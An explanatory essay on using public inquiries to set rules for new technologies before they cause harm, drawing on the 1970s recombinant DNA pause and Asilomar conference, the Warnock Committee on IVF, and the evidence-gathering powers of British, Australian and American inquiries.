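# Public inquiries as a way to set rules for a technology before it does harm

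## What a public inquiry is and why one might come before any harm

A public inquiry is a temporary body that a government or legislature appoints to gather evidence on a question, usually in public, and to report on it. Most inquiries are set up after something has gone wrong. For example, ministers may ask a judge to find out why a hospital harmed its patients for years or why a tower block burned. In a much smaller number, a committee or commission proposes rules for a technology while its dangers are still mostly predictions. Two cases from the 1970s and 1980s did most to shape this practice. One concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The other concerned in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise a human egg in the laboratory.

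### Looking back and looking ahead

Current British definitions leave little room for an inquiry that looks ahead. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes an inquiry in its guide *Public inquiries* as examining public concern about "a particular event or set of events". The guide also cites Jason Beer, the leading British authority on inquiry law, who holds that every inquiry addresses three questions: what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and how to stop it happening again. These questions suit lawyers, and judges or former judges have chaired 64% of the British inquiries launched since 1990. In a review for the Nuffield Foundation, also titled *Public inquiries*, Williams (2026) finds that inquiries typically follow wrongful harm to people that state institutions caused, failed to prevent or failed to put right.

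Older and broader usage does include forward-looking inquiries. The House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee (2005) called the term "a loose one", since people apply it both to investigations of accidents and to commissions of experts who propose reforms of public policy, though the committee confined its own study to inquiries into controversial events. In a chapter written in late 2009, the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) separated investigatory inquiries, which establish facts and allocate responsibility, from policy inquiries, which advise a government on areas that are new or unusually complex. Investigatory inquiries need people skilled in following paper trails and using compulsory powers, while policy inquiries need people who can run a research programme, bring several disciplines together and compare options.

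A forward-looking inquiry is a policy inquiry into a technology that has not yet done serious harm. This changes what it can achieve. Geoffrey Howe, who chaired a hospital inquiry in the 1960s and later became a cabinet minister, identified six functions of an inquiry, which the Public Administration Select Committee adopted: establishing the facts, learning from events, catharsis, reassurance, accountability and blame, and serving the government's political needs. Without a disaster there is no disputed sequence of events to reconstruct and nobody to blame, and Williams allows that catharsis may be irrelevant where no member of the public has suffered harm. An inquiry can still produce lessons, though it has to draw on experiments, analogies and expert opinion. It can also still provide reassurance and serve the government's political needs, which is a reason for caution. The ALRC's list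 of reasons for appointing inquiries includes the wish to appear active on a controversial issue and the wish for independent analysis that supports an answer the government already prefers, and an inquiry can satisfy both as easily before a disaster as after one.

### The main forms

The grandest form of public inquiry in Commonwealth countries is the royal commission, which the Crown appoints, often with legal power to compel evidence. In New Zealand, however, the Law Commission found no significant legal distinction between a royal commission and an ordinary commission of inquiry, only a possible difference in prestige. Britain set up more than 350 royal commissions between 1831 and 1900, according to the ALRC, but now hardly uses them. In the twentieth century, the work passed largely to departmental committees. Ministers appoint these without a statute, and witnesses choose whether to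 give evidence. The Warnock Committee, which examined IVF, was one.

A statutory inquiry gets its legal powers from an act, in Britain usually the Inquiries Act 2005. Section 1 allows a minister to call one where "particular events" have caused or could cause public concern, or where the public fears that such events have occurred. Read literally, the section does not suit a technology whose dangers all lie ahead, though a first birth or a first laboratory escape might count as the event. A parliamentary select committee is made up of legislators who choose their own subjects and question witnesses themselves. The American political scientist Lawrence Lowell thought in 1908 that such committees suited distinctly political matters, and that an appointed commission was better when outside experts' judgment was needed.

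In the United States a president can create a commission by executive order and Congress can create one by statute. Congress created its best-known commission after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also created the bioethics commission that reported on human genetic engineering in 1982, when the techniques had barely reached the clinic. Scientists' conferences and local review boards are borderline cases of a public inquiry. At a scientists' conference, such as the one at Asilomar in California in 1975, researchers meet to agree limits on their own work. A local review board is a panel of residents or officials that examines work in its own area. Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed one in 1976 to consider recombinant DNA experiments at the city's universities.

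### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known argument about when to act on a new technology comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that people can change a technology early in its life but don't yet know what harms to guard against. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

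Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design of cars or how people used them, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or what cars would do to social life. Today anyone can list these effects, but change is slow because many other technologies have grown up around the car and would have to change with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that constituencies gather around an established technology and defend it, which creates a political obstacle to change.

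Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this problem, because people who decide about a new technology cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He argued that they should therefore prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little expense. He called this property corrigibility, and accepted that corrigible decisions usually cost more.

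Croy objects that this advice is empty if prediction really is impossible, because the right amount to spend on detecting and correcting errors depends on how bad the errors are likely to be. In 1908 nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew that the fumes would matter. Croy argues instead that foresight is a matter of degree. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for instance, were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. The objection seems right, and it strengthens the case for early inquiries, since somebody has to find out how much can be foreseen about a particular technology.

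Experience since 1980 also counts against the strictest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that new technologies often do harm by familiar routes, because their pollutants and waste follow chemistry that regulators already understand. Control is hardest where the mechanism of harm is itself a discovery, as when chemists found that refrigerant gases destroy ozone, or where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology. It is also hard where one name covers many different activities, as the article says of artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and climate engineering. Recombinant DNA was easy to control, even though experts in the early 1970s could not agree whether the danger was real. Public agencies paid for much of the research and could attach conditions, and the researchers formed a small, close network.

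### What an early inquiry can offer

An inquiry can help with the shortage of knowledge by bringing together what different specialists know and sorting the familiar risks from the obscure ones. It can also give people a reason to pause while they learn more, as the recombinant DNA researchers did. But it cannot take evidence about accidents that have not happened, and the witnesses who know a new technology best are usually the people building it.

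Some questions, though, need little forecasting. How much protection a human embryo deserves is a moral question, and a committee can reason about it before anyone knows how widely clinics will use IVF. The IVF inquiry began in July 1982, four years after the birth of the first IVF baby. That birth had caused anxiety that "events were moving too fast for their implications to be assimilated", according to the committee's report, quoted in the Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*. Ministers told the House of Lords that people had come to see the issues as wider than medical ethics and fit for the scrutiny of society as a whole, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. The committee was chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its terms of reference (the written statement of what an inquiry must examine) covered "recent and potential developments", according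 to Hansard (1984). The word "potential" let members consider techniques that did not yet exist.

An early inquiry has the advantage of coming before a technology becomes hard to control. Norman Fowler, the minister who appointed the committee, told the Commons in November 1984 that the issues could not be left for decision "by default by those working in the field", according to Hansard (1984). About 600 IVF babies had been born worldwide by then, more than 200 of them in Britain. There were still few enough clinics for a new licensing system to be practical, but that opportunity was already shrinking. Fowler also told the Commons that infertility services were expanding rapidly, that some clinics kept frozen embryos, and that the only controls were guidelines from medical and scientific bodies.

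As the ALRC stresses, an inquiry has no power to carry out its own recommendations, so it cannot close that window itself. But it can recommend rules and institutions that outlast it. The Warnock Committee proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research and a permanent statutory body to license clinics and laboratories. Its members expected new issues to arise and existing limits to need changing. A fixed limit overseen by a permanent regulator comes close to the correctable decision that Collingridge recommended, and it means a temporary committee does not have to foresee everything.

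### The two main cases in outline

| Date | Recombinant DNA | IVF |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Scientists at a research conference publish the first warning about possible hazards | |
| 1974 | Leading researchers call for a voluntary pause on some experiments | |
| 1975 | The Asilomar conference agrees terms for resuming work | |
| 1976 | The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues safety rules; Britain creates the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group | |
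| 1978 | | Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, is born in Oldham, England |
| 1982 | | The government appoints the Warnock Committee |
| 1984 | | The committee reports, with 63 recommendations |
| 1990 | | Parliament passes the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act |
| 1991 | | The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) begins licensing clinics and embryo research |

Recombinant DNA went from first warning to working rules in three years, while IVF took thirteen years to go from the first birth to a working regulator. The committee on IVF reported in two years, compared with an average of just over three for British inquiries launched since 1990, by the Institute for Government's count. Most of the delay came in the six years between the report and the act, which Parliament passed "after consideration of the report", according to the explanatory notes to the *Human Fertilisation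 and Embryology Act 2008* (2008).

### Three tests

The absence of a disaster is a poor measure of success. Recombinant DNA research resumed without a catastrophe, but by the argument of *Social Control of Technological Risks*, that could be due to good management or to luck. Three other tests depend less on luck.

An inquiry may fail to get the information it needs for two reasons. Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet, which is Collingridge's problem, and legal powers can't help. In other cases, a company or laboratory knows the answer but doesn't share it. The power to compel witnesses and documents then matters a great deal, and many inquiries don't have it.

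Another test is legitimacy, meaning whether people accepted the result, including those who disagreed with it. The ALRC holds that the public accepts an inquiry's decisions more readily when it sees the inquiry as independent of ministers and other influential interests. Requiring unanimity would be too strict. Seven of the sixteen members of the Warnock Committee signed dissents on embryo research, according to Michael Meacher, who spoke for the opposition in the November 1984 debate recorded in Hansard. A fairer standard is whether the people who lost the argument obeyed the rule and sought changes to it openly instead of evading it.

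The last test is whether the rules lasted. A rule can become as entrenched as a technology and survive only because nobody wants to reopen the quarrel, so long life alone is weak evidence of success. Fowler warned the Commons that in such a fast-moving field Parliament could not expect "to reach conclusions which will hold for all time", so the test has to allow for revision. If regulators relax a rule in stages as evidence comes in, as the NIH did with its recombinant DNA rules from 1978, the system has lasted even when little of the original text survives.

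## When to begin: the recombinant DNA pause and the Asilomar conference

Collingridge's dilemma is that rules for a technology must be written either early, when its harms can only be guessed at, or late, when practice is settled and hard to change. Molecular biologists faced this choice over recombinant DNA in 1973 and 1974. They started early and asked one another to postpone the most worrying experiments in the meantime. No government had appointed them, but the NIH adopted their conclusions as interim rules the day after they finished.

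### The experiment with SV40

SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Vaccine makers used to grow poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, and in the early 1960s researchers discovered that some lots of polio vaccine had contained SV40. Ten years later Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was using the virus to study how genes work in animal cells. His group planned to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, meant to put the joined molecule into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy the viral genes for study.

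Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Pollack feared that gut bacteria might carry cancer genes. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted colleagues and shelved the plan that autumn. Mertz went further and gave up cloning altogether (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). In 1972 she found a much simpler way to join DNA. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, she said she had sterilised it.

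Nobody needed an inquiry at this stage, because one telephone call could reach the person in charge. Berg did organise a meeting on the safety of tumour viruses, at Asilomar in January 1973. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no case of a known virus causing human cancer. Recombinant DNA does not appear in the proceedings. Berg also had the laboratory's staff tested for antibodies to SV40. Yi reports that all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none fell ill, so ordinary precautions were evidently not preventing exposure.

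### The signals of 1973

The technique then became easy, and it spread. Mertz's method used an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the enzyme to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and the new plasmid worked inside *E. coli*. That June, Boyer described the result at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a specialists' meeting in New Hampshire. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the attendees who had not yet gone home took about half an hour to vote for a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also voted to publish the letter, which *Science* printed in September.

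By October Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had put frog DNA into *E. coli*, where the bacteria copied it and began making RNA from it. Other laboratories were now asking Cohen for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them were planning the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. One group's restraint no longer protected anybody, which was probably the best reason to act collectively.

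The response was still slow. The academy passed the question to Berg, who gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. The call for a pause was published thirteen months after the Gordon Conference, and until then, only scientists' own consciences held the work back.

### The Berg letter

Berg and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), usually known as the Berg letter, in *Science*, on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

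- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that those strains did not already have, or combinations of resistance unknown in nature;
- linking DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The signatories asked colleagues to carefully weigh any plan to join other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee, which became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

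Cohen learned that the committee included no plasmid specialists, worried that it would single out plasmid research, and threatened to write a separate letter. Berg invited Cohen to sign the committee's letter, and Boyer signed too, so the signatories included the two people whose technique had caused the alarm. The academy's president insisted that the document not look like a private letter between scientists, so the group formally became an academy committee.

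### Why the pause held

The organisers Berg and Singer describe the pause as "universally observed" in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* repeats the phrase. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach became known. Neither Fredrickson nor Yi reports one.

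The pause was easier to keep because the researchers formed a small, close network and a few of them controlled the materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme, and Cohen had the best-known plasmid. Public funding gave agencies leverage over the researchers, and NIH grants also went to some European laboratories. In France, the state research agency reviewed grants in the summer of 1974 and imposed a moratorium modeled on the American one, so the pause was hardly voluntary for French laboratories. Concern for reputation also discouraged violations, since scientists earn credit by publishing, and anyone who broke the pause would have had to admit it in print or keep the result quiet.

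It also helped that the Berg committee had asked for little. The pause covered two types of experiment, left plenty of interesting work open, and lasted seven months, with a conference already promised.

Scientists in the same circle did not always keep promises made on other terms. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had made hybrid viruses containing SV40 genes, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, pressed for samples in 1971. Lewis persuaded the NIH to require anyone who received such viruses to sign a memorandum about precautions. Some who signed did not honour it, Fredrickson reports. The 1974 pause came before there was a biotechnology industry, and commercial competition later put rules under strain as well. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and they kept working with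 the clones for a time after discovering the mistake.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The main conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 in Pacific Grove, California. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research, people the session chairs chose, and experts who could help assess the hazards. They did not ask governments or agencies to send representatives. The National Science Foundation and the NIH's National Cancer Institute paid for the conference. Reporters could attend on condition that they filed no stories until it ended.

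Three working groups brought proposals. The plasmid group had written a long, cautious scheme for classifying experiments. The animal virus group had misunderstood its deadline and drafted two pages on arrival, recommending existing cancer-virus precautions for most experiments. Only Lewis dissented, wanting the work to wait for safer carriers of the DNA. The group on DNA from higher organisms put experiments with random fragments of an animal's genes in its highest hazard class, which dismayed researchers without access to high-containment laboratories.

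Much of the argument was about who was competent to judge. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which members of the plasmid group had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they conceded they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now called for ending the pause without imposing the restrictions the plasmid group wanted. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months.

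Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, did most to find a way forward by promoting biological containment, which meant working with bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some specialists stayed up that night and designed a safer virus for carrying genes into bacteria. The following evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and liability to the scientists, and one lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish writing the rules themselves.

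The organising committee wrote a provisional statement overnight and gave everyone a copy on the last morning. Berg wanted an informal consensus, but Brenner pushed for a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and nearly everyone voted in favour. Participants spent the rest of the morning on details and tried several times to amend the definitions of hazard. When the first lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested at having to vote on wording that nobody had seen. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Some of the votes in favour were reluctant. Anderson told Fredrickson in 1990 that he had voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

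The organisers then redrafted the text to reflect the votes and later written comments. The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most work go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. Berg and colleagues wanted scientists to keep deferring the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, the cloning of toxin genes, and large cultures that might make harmful products. Protection would be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved, with annual meetings to reassess it. They expected some of their estimates to be wrong and made them easy to correct, much as Collingridge would recommend five years later.

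### What the scientists left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the technique. Yi takes this from *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), by the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whose criticisms Fredrickson also summarises. Krimsky objected to how the organisers chose participants, the unclear decision-making, the limits on discussion, the lack of public participation and the handling of dissent. He thought the organisers could have sought nominations from infectious-disease bodies, for example, or invited environmental and workers' health groups, but admitted that they might then have lost control of the issues.

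The record supports much of this. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists who wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. One signatory, Ethan Signer of MIT, had proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research, and the organisers did not invite him.

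Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha make the broadest criticism of Asilomar in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They argue that the scientists narrowed a public question to the risks they knew best, then expected everyone else to defer to them. Senator Edward Kennedy objected at the time that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". The conference also did not address the release of engineered organisms into the environment, patents or the effects on farmers. These became the subjects of the long fight over genetically modified crops, which Jasanoff and her co-authors see as the public reopening all the questions that Asilomar had excluded.

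That last step is open to doubt, because the conference also passed over the economics of medicine, yet the essay concedes that medical biotechnology met with much greater political acceptance than crops. But the criticism of the process does not depend on that step. Objections to the NIH's draft rules in 1976 went beyond the biology. Yi reports that the historian Susan Wright, author of *Molecular Politics*, sorted the critics at a public hearing into people who thought too little was known about the biological risks, people who worried that privately funded research would escape the rules, and people who wanted more public representation.

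Leaving weapons out of the discussion at Asilomar proved a serious mistake. The subject seemed closed because the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, was due to take effect a month later, on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, according to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. A frank discussion of weapons would probably not have exposed the programme, but it might have made the rest of the world less ready to treat accidents as the only danger.

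Money was also left out of the discussion. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen and Boyer technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause. Morrow wrote to Berg about the application a month before the conference, and Berg worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety. Most participants did not know about it. Cobb, a historian of genetics, thinks that if the news had come out, people would have seen the effort at self-regulation as a way to get rich quickly. An inquiry that asked its members to declare their interests would have had to deal with the patent openly.

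### The organisers' reply

Berg and Singer answered the critics on the conference's twentieth anniversary. They wrote that they had deliberately left out ethics, partly for lack of time and partly because applications to humans were too speculative to consider. The urgent question in 1975 was safety. They could also point out that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, that governments had relaxed the rules as evidence came in, and that Congress had not passed restrictive laws.

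The reply is convincing about time, since the conference barely finished its agenda, but weaker about speculation. Lay people and scientists were already widely discussing human genetic engineering in 1973, according to a magazine report quoted in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States. In a 2008 article quoted in *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, Berg gave another motive, recalling a fear that public debate would place "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. That comes close to conceding Krimsky's point about control.

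### The meeting of 2025

About 300 people from six continents went to Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers, led by the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy, wanted a broader group than the original conference had. They invited social scientists, activists, artists, members of Indigenous peoples and young researchers, who made up a fifth of the participants. The agenda also included biological weapons this time.

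The meeting reached no common verdict on the 1975 model and issued no single statement. Participants drafted and revised texts for three months afterwards and published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Two entreaties on the use of biotechnology in conservation only set out the arguments on each side. Cobb, who was there, reports that despite the wide guest list nobody debated human genetic engineering or experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had proposed the second subject.

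The 2025 meeting did not satisfy outside critics either. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported that campaigners and academics had issued an open statement challenging the democratic legitimacy of any conclusions the meeting might reach. The two meetings suggest a trade-off that Krimsky had partly recognized. The 1975 conference reached a decision because it had one narrow question and a fairly uniform group to answer it, while the larger 2025 meeting heard more of the people affected and decided much less. Cobb concluded instead that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict.

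### When an early start is too early

Debating early also has drawbacks, mainly that a pause can stop the research that would show whether the pause was necessary. Fredrickson points out that the answers in 1975 eventually had to come from the experiments that the scientists had set aside. An organiser should therefore ask what people can learn while the work is on hold. In this case, Anderson and another British researcher, William Smith, had tested whether the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived in the human gut and passed its plasmids on, and they could present evidence at Asilomar that the risk was low. If nobody can name a study of that kind, people will know no more when the pause ends than when it began.

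An inquiry also begins too early if nobody can say what should stop. The Berg committee named two types of experiment and described how each might do harm. Two years earlier, a general inquiry into gene splicing would have had only one laboratory's unfinished plan to examine, and Berg had already shelved it. Endless hypothetical cases are a sign that an inquiry may have begun too early, and Asilomar had some of this trouble. Its group on higher organisms had so little evidence that it assigned containment levels more or less arbitrarily.

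Rules that were too strict do limited damage if regulators loosen them promptly. Participants at a 1977 conference dismissed the fear that the laboratory strain would turn into a dangerous germ, and the NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978. But Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that some agencies still judged engineered plants by criteria they did not apply to new varieties from ordinary breeding. Local rules around Boston seem to have done less harm than scientists feared. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) finds that they enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there and did not hinder research.

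Berg was less sure in March 1977, when Congress was threatening legislation. A television interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out. Berg replied that it had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute.

These tests suit questions about physical danger, where an inquiry needs evidence that does not yet exist. They are less useful for the subject Baltimore ruled out, the alteration of human genes. In 1975 nobody could have written sensible safety rules for it, but a different committee could have considered whether anyone should do it and who should decide.

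## Choosing a legal form and the powers to obtain evidence

The Warnock Committee considered the sort of question that Baltimore had ruled out at Asilomar. As a departmental committee, it could not legally compel witnesses to give evidence, so a clinic could lawfully withhold its records. The members still got the evidence they needed, but for reasons that would not apply to every technology.

### Why the Warnock Committee managed without powers

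British embryologists and clinicians stood to gain from a clear rule. No statute dealt with IVF in 1982, so a hostile Parliament could have stopped the work at any time, and in February 1985 a majority of MPs voted for a bill that would have ended embryo research. Those who wanted to continue therefore had good reason to explain their work to a committee that might recommend permitting it in law. They still wanted clear rules after the committee reported, and in 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, six years before the statutory one began work.

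The committee's hardest question, the moral standing of the embryo, also did not depend on clinics' files, and researchers had published most of the biology.

Voluntary evidence works much less well when witnesses benefit from silence. For example, most people at Asilomar knew nothing about Stanford's patent application. A committee without powers to compel evidence could have asked for it only if somebody already suspected it existed, and Stanford could have refused.

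Statutory powers also have drawbacks. The Institute for Government notes that non-statutory inquiries have a reputation for being less adversarial and have more freedom to decide how they work. A witness who faces a penalty usually brings a lawyer, and a scientist with a lawyer is less likely to speculate aloud about what might go wrong, although such speculation is much of what an early inquiry is meant to gather.

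### The Inquiries Act 2005

Most British inquiries now use the *Inquiries Act 2005*. Before that, ministers drew on at least ten pieces of legislation, by the Institute for Government's count. Cost was another reason for the change. The inquiry into Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot civilians in Londonderry in 1972, took 12 years and cost £192 million. It was a significant driver of the act, according to Local Government Lawyer.

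A minister appoints the panel and sets its terms of reference, and the panel can use its powers only within those terms. Under section 2 it cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it need not avoid a finding just because readers might infer liability from it. The bar on ruling on liability does not hinder an inquiry into a technology that has harmed nobody.

Section 17 leaves procedure to the chair, who can take evidence on oath and must act fairly and avoid unnecessary cost. The main power, in section 21, lets the chair require a person by written notice to attend and testify, supply a written statement, or produce documents. The chair can also require "any other thing" for inspection, examination or testing. In an inquiry into a new technology, that could mean a device or a laboratory sample, so the panel would not have to rely on the maker's description.

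A person who receives a notice can object that compliance is impossible or unreasonable. The chair decides, and must consider how important the information is likely to be. The explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* give the example of an organisation that has two weeks to find every document on a topic among thousands of files. The chair might extend the deadline or ask for less. The notes predict that formal notices will be rare, because past inquiries found that the vast majority of people complied with informal requests.

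Under section 35, it is an offence to ignore a notice without a reasonable excuse, or to distort evidence or hide or destroy a relevant document while the inquiry is running. The maximum sentence is 51 weeks in prison in England and Wales and six months in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and the maximum fine is £1,000. A company cannot go to prison, and a large one would hardly notice the fine, so section 36 is the more serious threat to a business. It lets the chair refer a refusal to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland, which can enforce the notice as if the dispute had arisen in its own proceedings. Anyone who still refuses risks punishment for contempt, including a fine with no fixed limit.

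Individuals sometimes refuse to provide information. Johnny Mercer, the veterans minister at the time, told the inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by British special forces in Afghanistan that he had heard of a soldier being asked to carry a weapon to plant on a body. Mercer repeatedly declined to name his sources and could have been jailed for refusing, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley.

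Under section 18 the public can normally attend hearings and see the evidence. Section 19 allows the minister, by notice, or the chair, by order, to restrict attendance or publication if the law or the public interest requires it, or if it helps the inquiry do its job. Possible grounds include risks to life, national security and the economy, and the disclosure of commercially sensitive information. Restrictions on publication last indefinitely unless somebody lifts them or the original notice or order has an end date.

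Peter Cory, a retired Canadian judge who had examined several killings in Northern Ireland for the British and Irish governments, said in 2005 that the minister's share of this power would make a meaningful inquiry impossible, and that he would advise Canadian judges not to serve on one. His objection is strongest when the government has something to hide. That can happen with new technologies, because governments fund much of the research and buy many of the resulting products.

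A minister can wait to decide about powers, because section 15 allows them to convert a running inquiry into a statutory one, with new terms of reference if necessary. The inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system, whose faulty accounts had led to the conviction of hundreds of branch managers, started without powers and gained them this way. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the act in 2024 advised ministers to keep this option in mind and use it if witnesses failed to cooperate. It suits an early inquiry, because the first requests can be friendly while everybody knows that a refusal may lead to conversion.

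### Whether section 1 covers an inquiry before any event

Conversion is possible only if the case also passes the "particular events" test in section 1 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*. Parliament has since updated the list of ministers in that section, but not the test.

On a narrow reading, the section applies only if something has already happened. It refers to events that "have caused" public concern or "may have occurred". Under the words "are capable of causing", the concern can come later, but the events must already have happened.

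The broader reading relies on the test being about concern rather than harm. An event can worry people without injuring anyone, and the minister judges whether the test is met. The official notes on section 1 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* support giving ministers some latitude. They say that the circumstances could not be specified more precisely, and that ministers could also act on fears that something had failed to happen or that a system was not working properly. A minister might argue that a new technology with no regulator fits that description. But the notes' own example is the 2001 inquiry into the case of Victoria Climbié, a child who had already died after social services failed to protect her.

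The narrow reading fits the act's wording better, but it would seldom stop a determined minister, because a new technology soon produces events to cite. Had the 2005 act been in force, a minister could have cited the birth of Louise Brown or, though it caused less public concern, the joining of two plasmids in 1973. Mertz's 1971 plan would have been much harder to use, because nobody had yet carried it out.

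Relying on a single event could also limit the evidence an inquiry can obtain. Section 21 covers documents that relate to "a matter in question at the inquiry". If the minister has justified the inquiry by pointing to one product, a company could argue that the section does not cover its papers about the next product. Broad terms of reference would reduce that risk. No minister appears to have used the act for a technology that had not yet done any harm, so the courts have not had to choose between the readings. A government that wanted certainty could ask Parliament for a short act setting up the one inquiry.

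### Royal commissions in Australia

This difficulty does not arise in Australian federal law. Section 1A of the *Royal Commissions Act 1902* allows the Governor-General to appoint commissioners to look into any matter connected with "any public purpose". The government makes the decision, and the Governor-General issues letters patent, the formal document that names the commissioners and sets their terms of reference.

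Commissioners have stronger powers than the chair of a British inquiry. They can summon witnesses, have absent ones arrested, and demand documents or written statements. Refusing a summons or demand carries up to two years in prison, and refusing again at another day's hearing is a separate offence. Lying to a commission carries up to five years. If its letters patent provide for it, a commission can also ask a judge for a search warrant when it suspects that somebody would hide or destroy evidence.

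South Australia has its own law, an act of 1917, under which the Governor appoints commissioners. They can compel witnesses and documents and can punish refusal with a fine or prison, as the state's Law Handbook explains in *What is a royal commission?* The state recognises both investigative commissions and advisory ones that help to form policy, according to *Changing South Australia's Royal Commissions Laws* (2021) on its consultation site, YourSAy. The government chose a royal commission for its inquiry into artificial intelligence, which the Department of the Premier and Cabinet announced in October 2026. A review by the former judge Ann Vanstone had recommended replacing the 1917 act with three tiers of inquiry of varying strength, so that smaller subjects would not need a full royal commission. Consultation closed in April 2021, and YourSAy still lists the outcome as pending.

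States can also grant powers to a federal commission. In January 2026 South Australia's Governor issued letters patent in support of the federal Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, which followed the attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025. State powers matter when an inquiry covers subjects that the states mostly run, such as schools or hospitals.

Canada gave strong powers to an inquiry into a project that had not yet been built. The Berger Inquiry, which examined a proposed northern pipeline, could summon witnesses and compel the production of documents.

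### American commissions and parliamentary committees

An American commission has only the legal powers that Congress gives it. A president who creates one by executive order can tell federal officials to cooperate, but cannot authorise it to issue subpoenas, which are enforceable orders to testify or hand over documents. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, President Barack Obama appointed a commission by executive order. The House of Representatives voted 420 to 1 to give it subpoena power, but the Senate never passed the bill, so the commission had to rely on the companies' cooperation.

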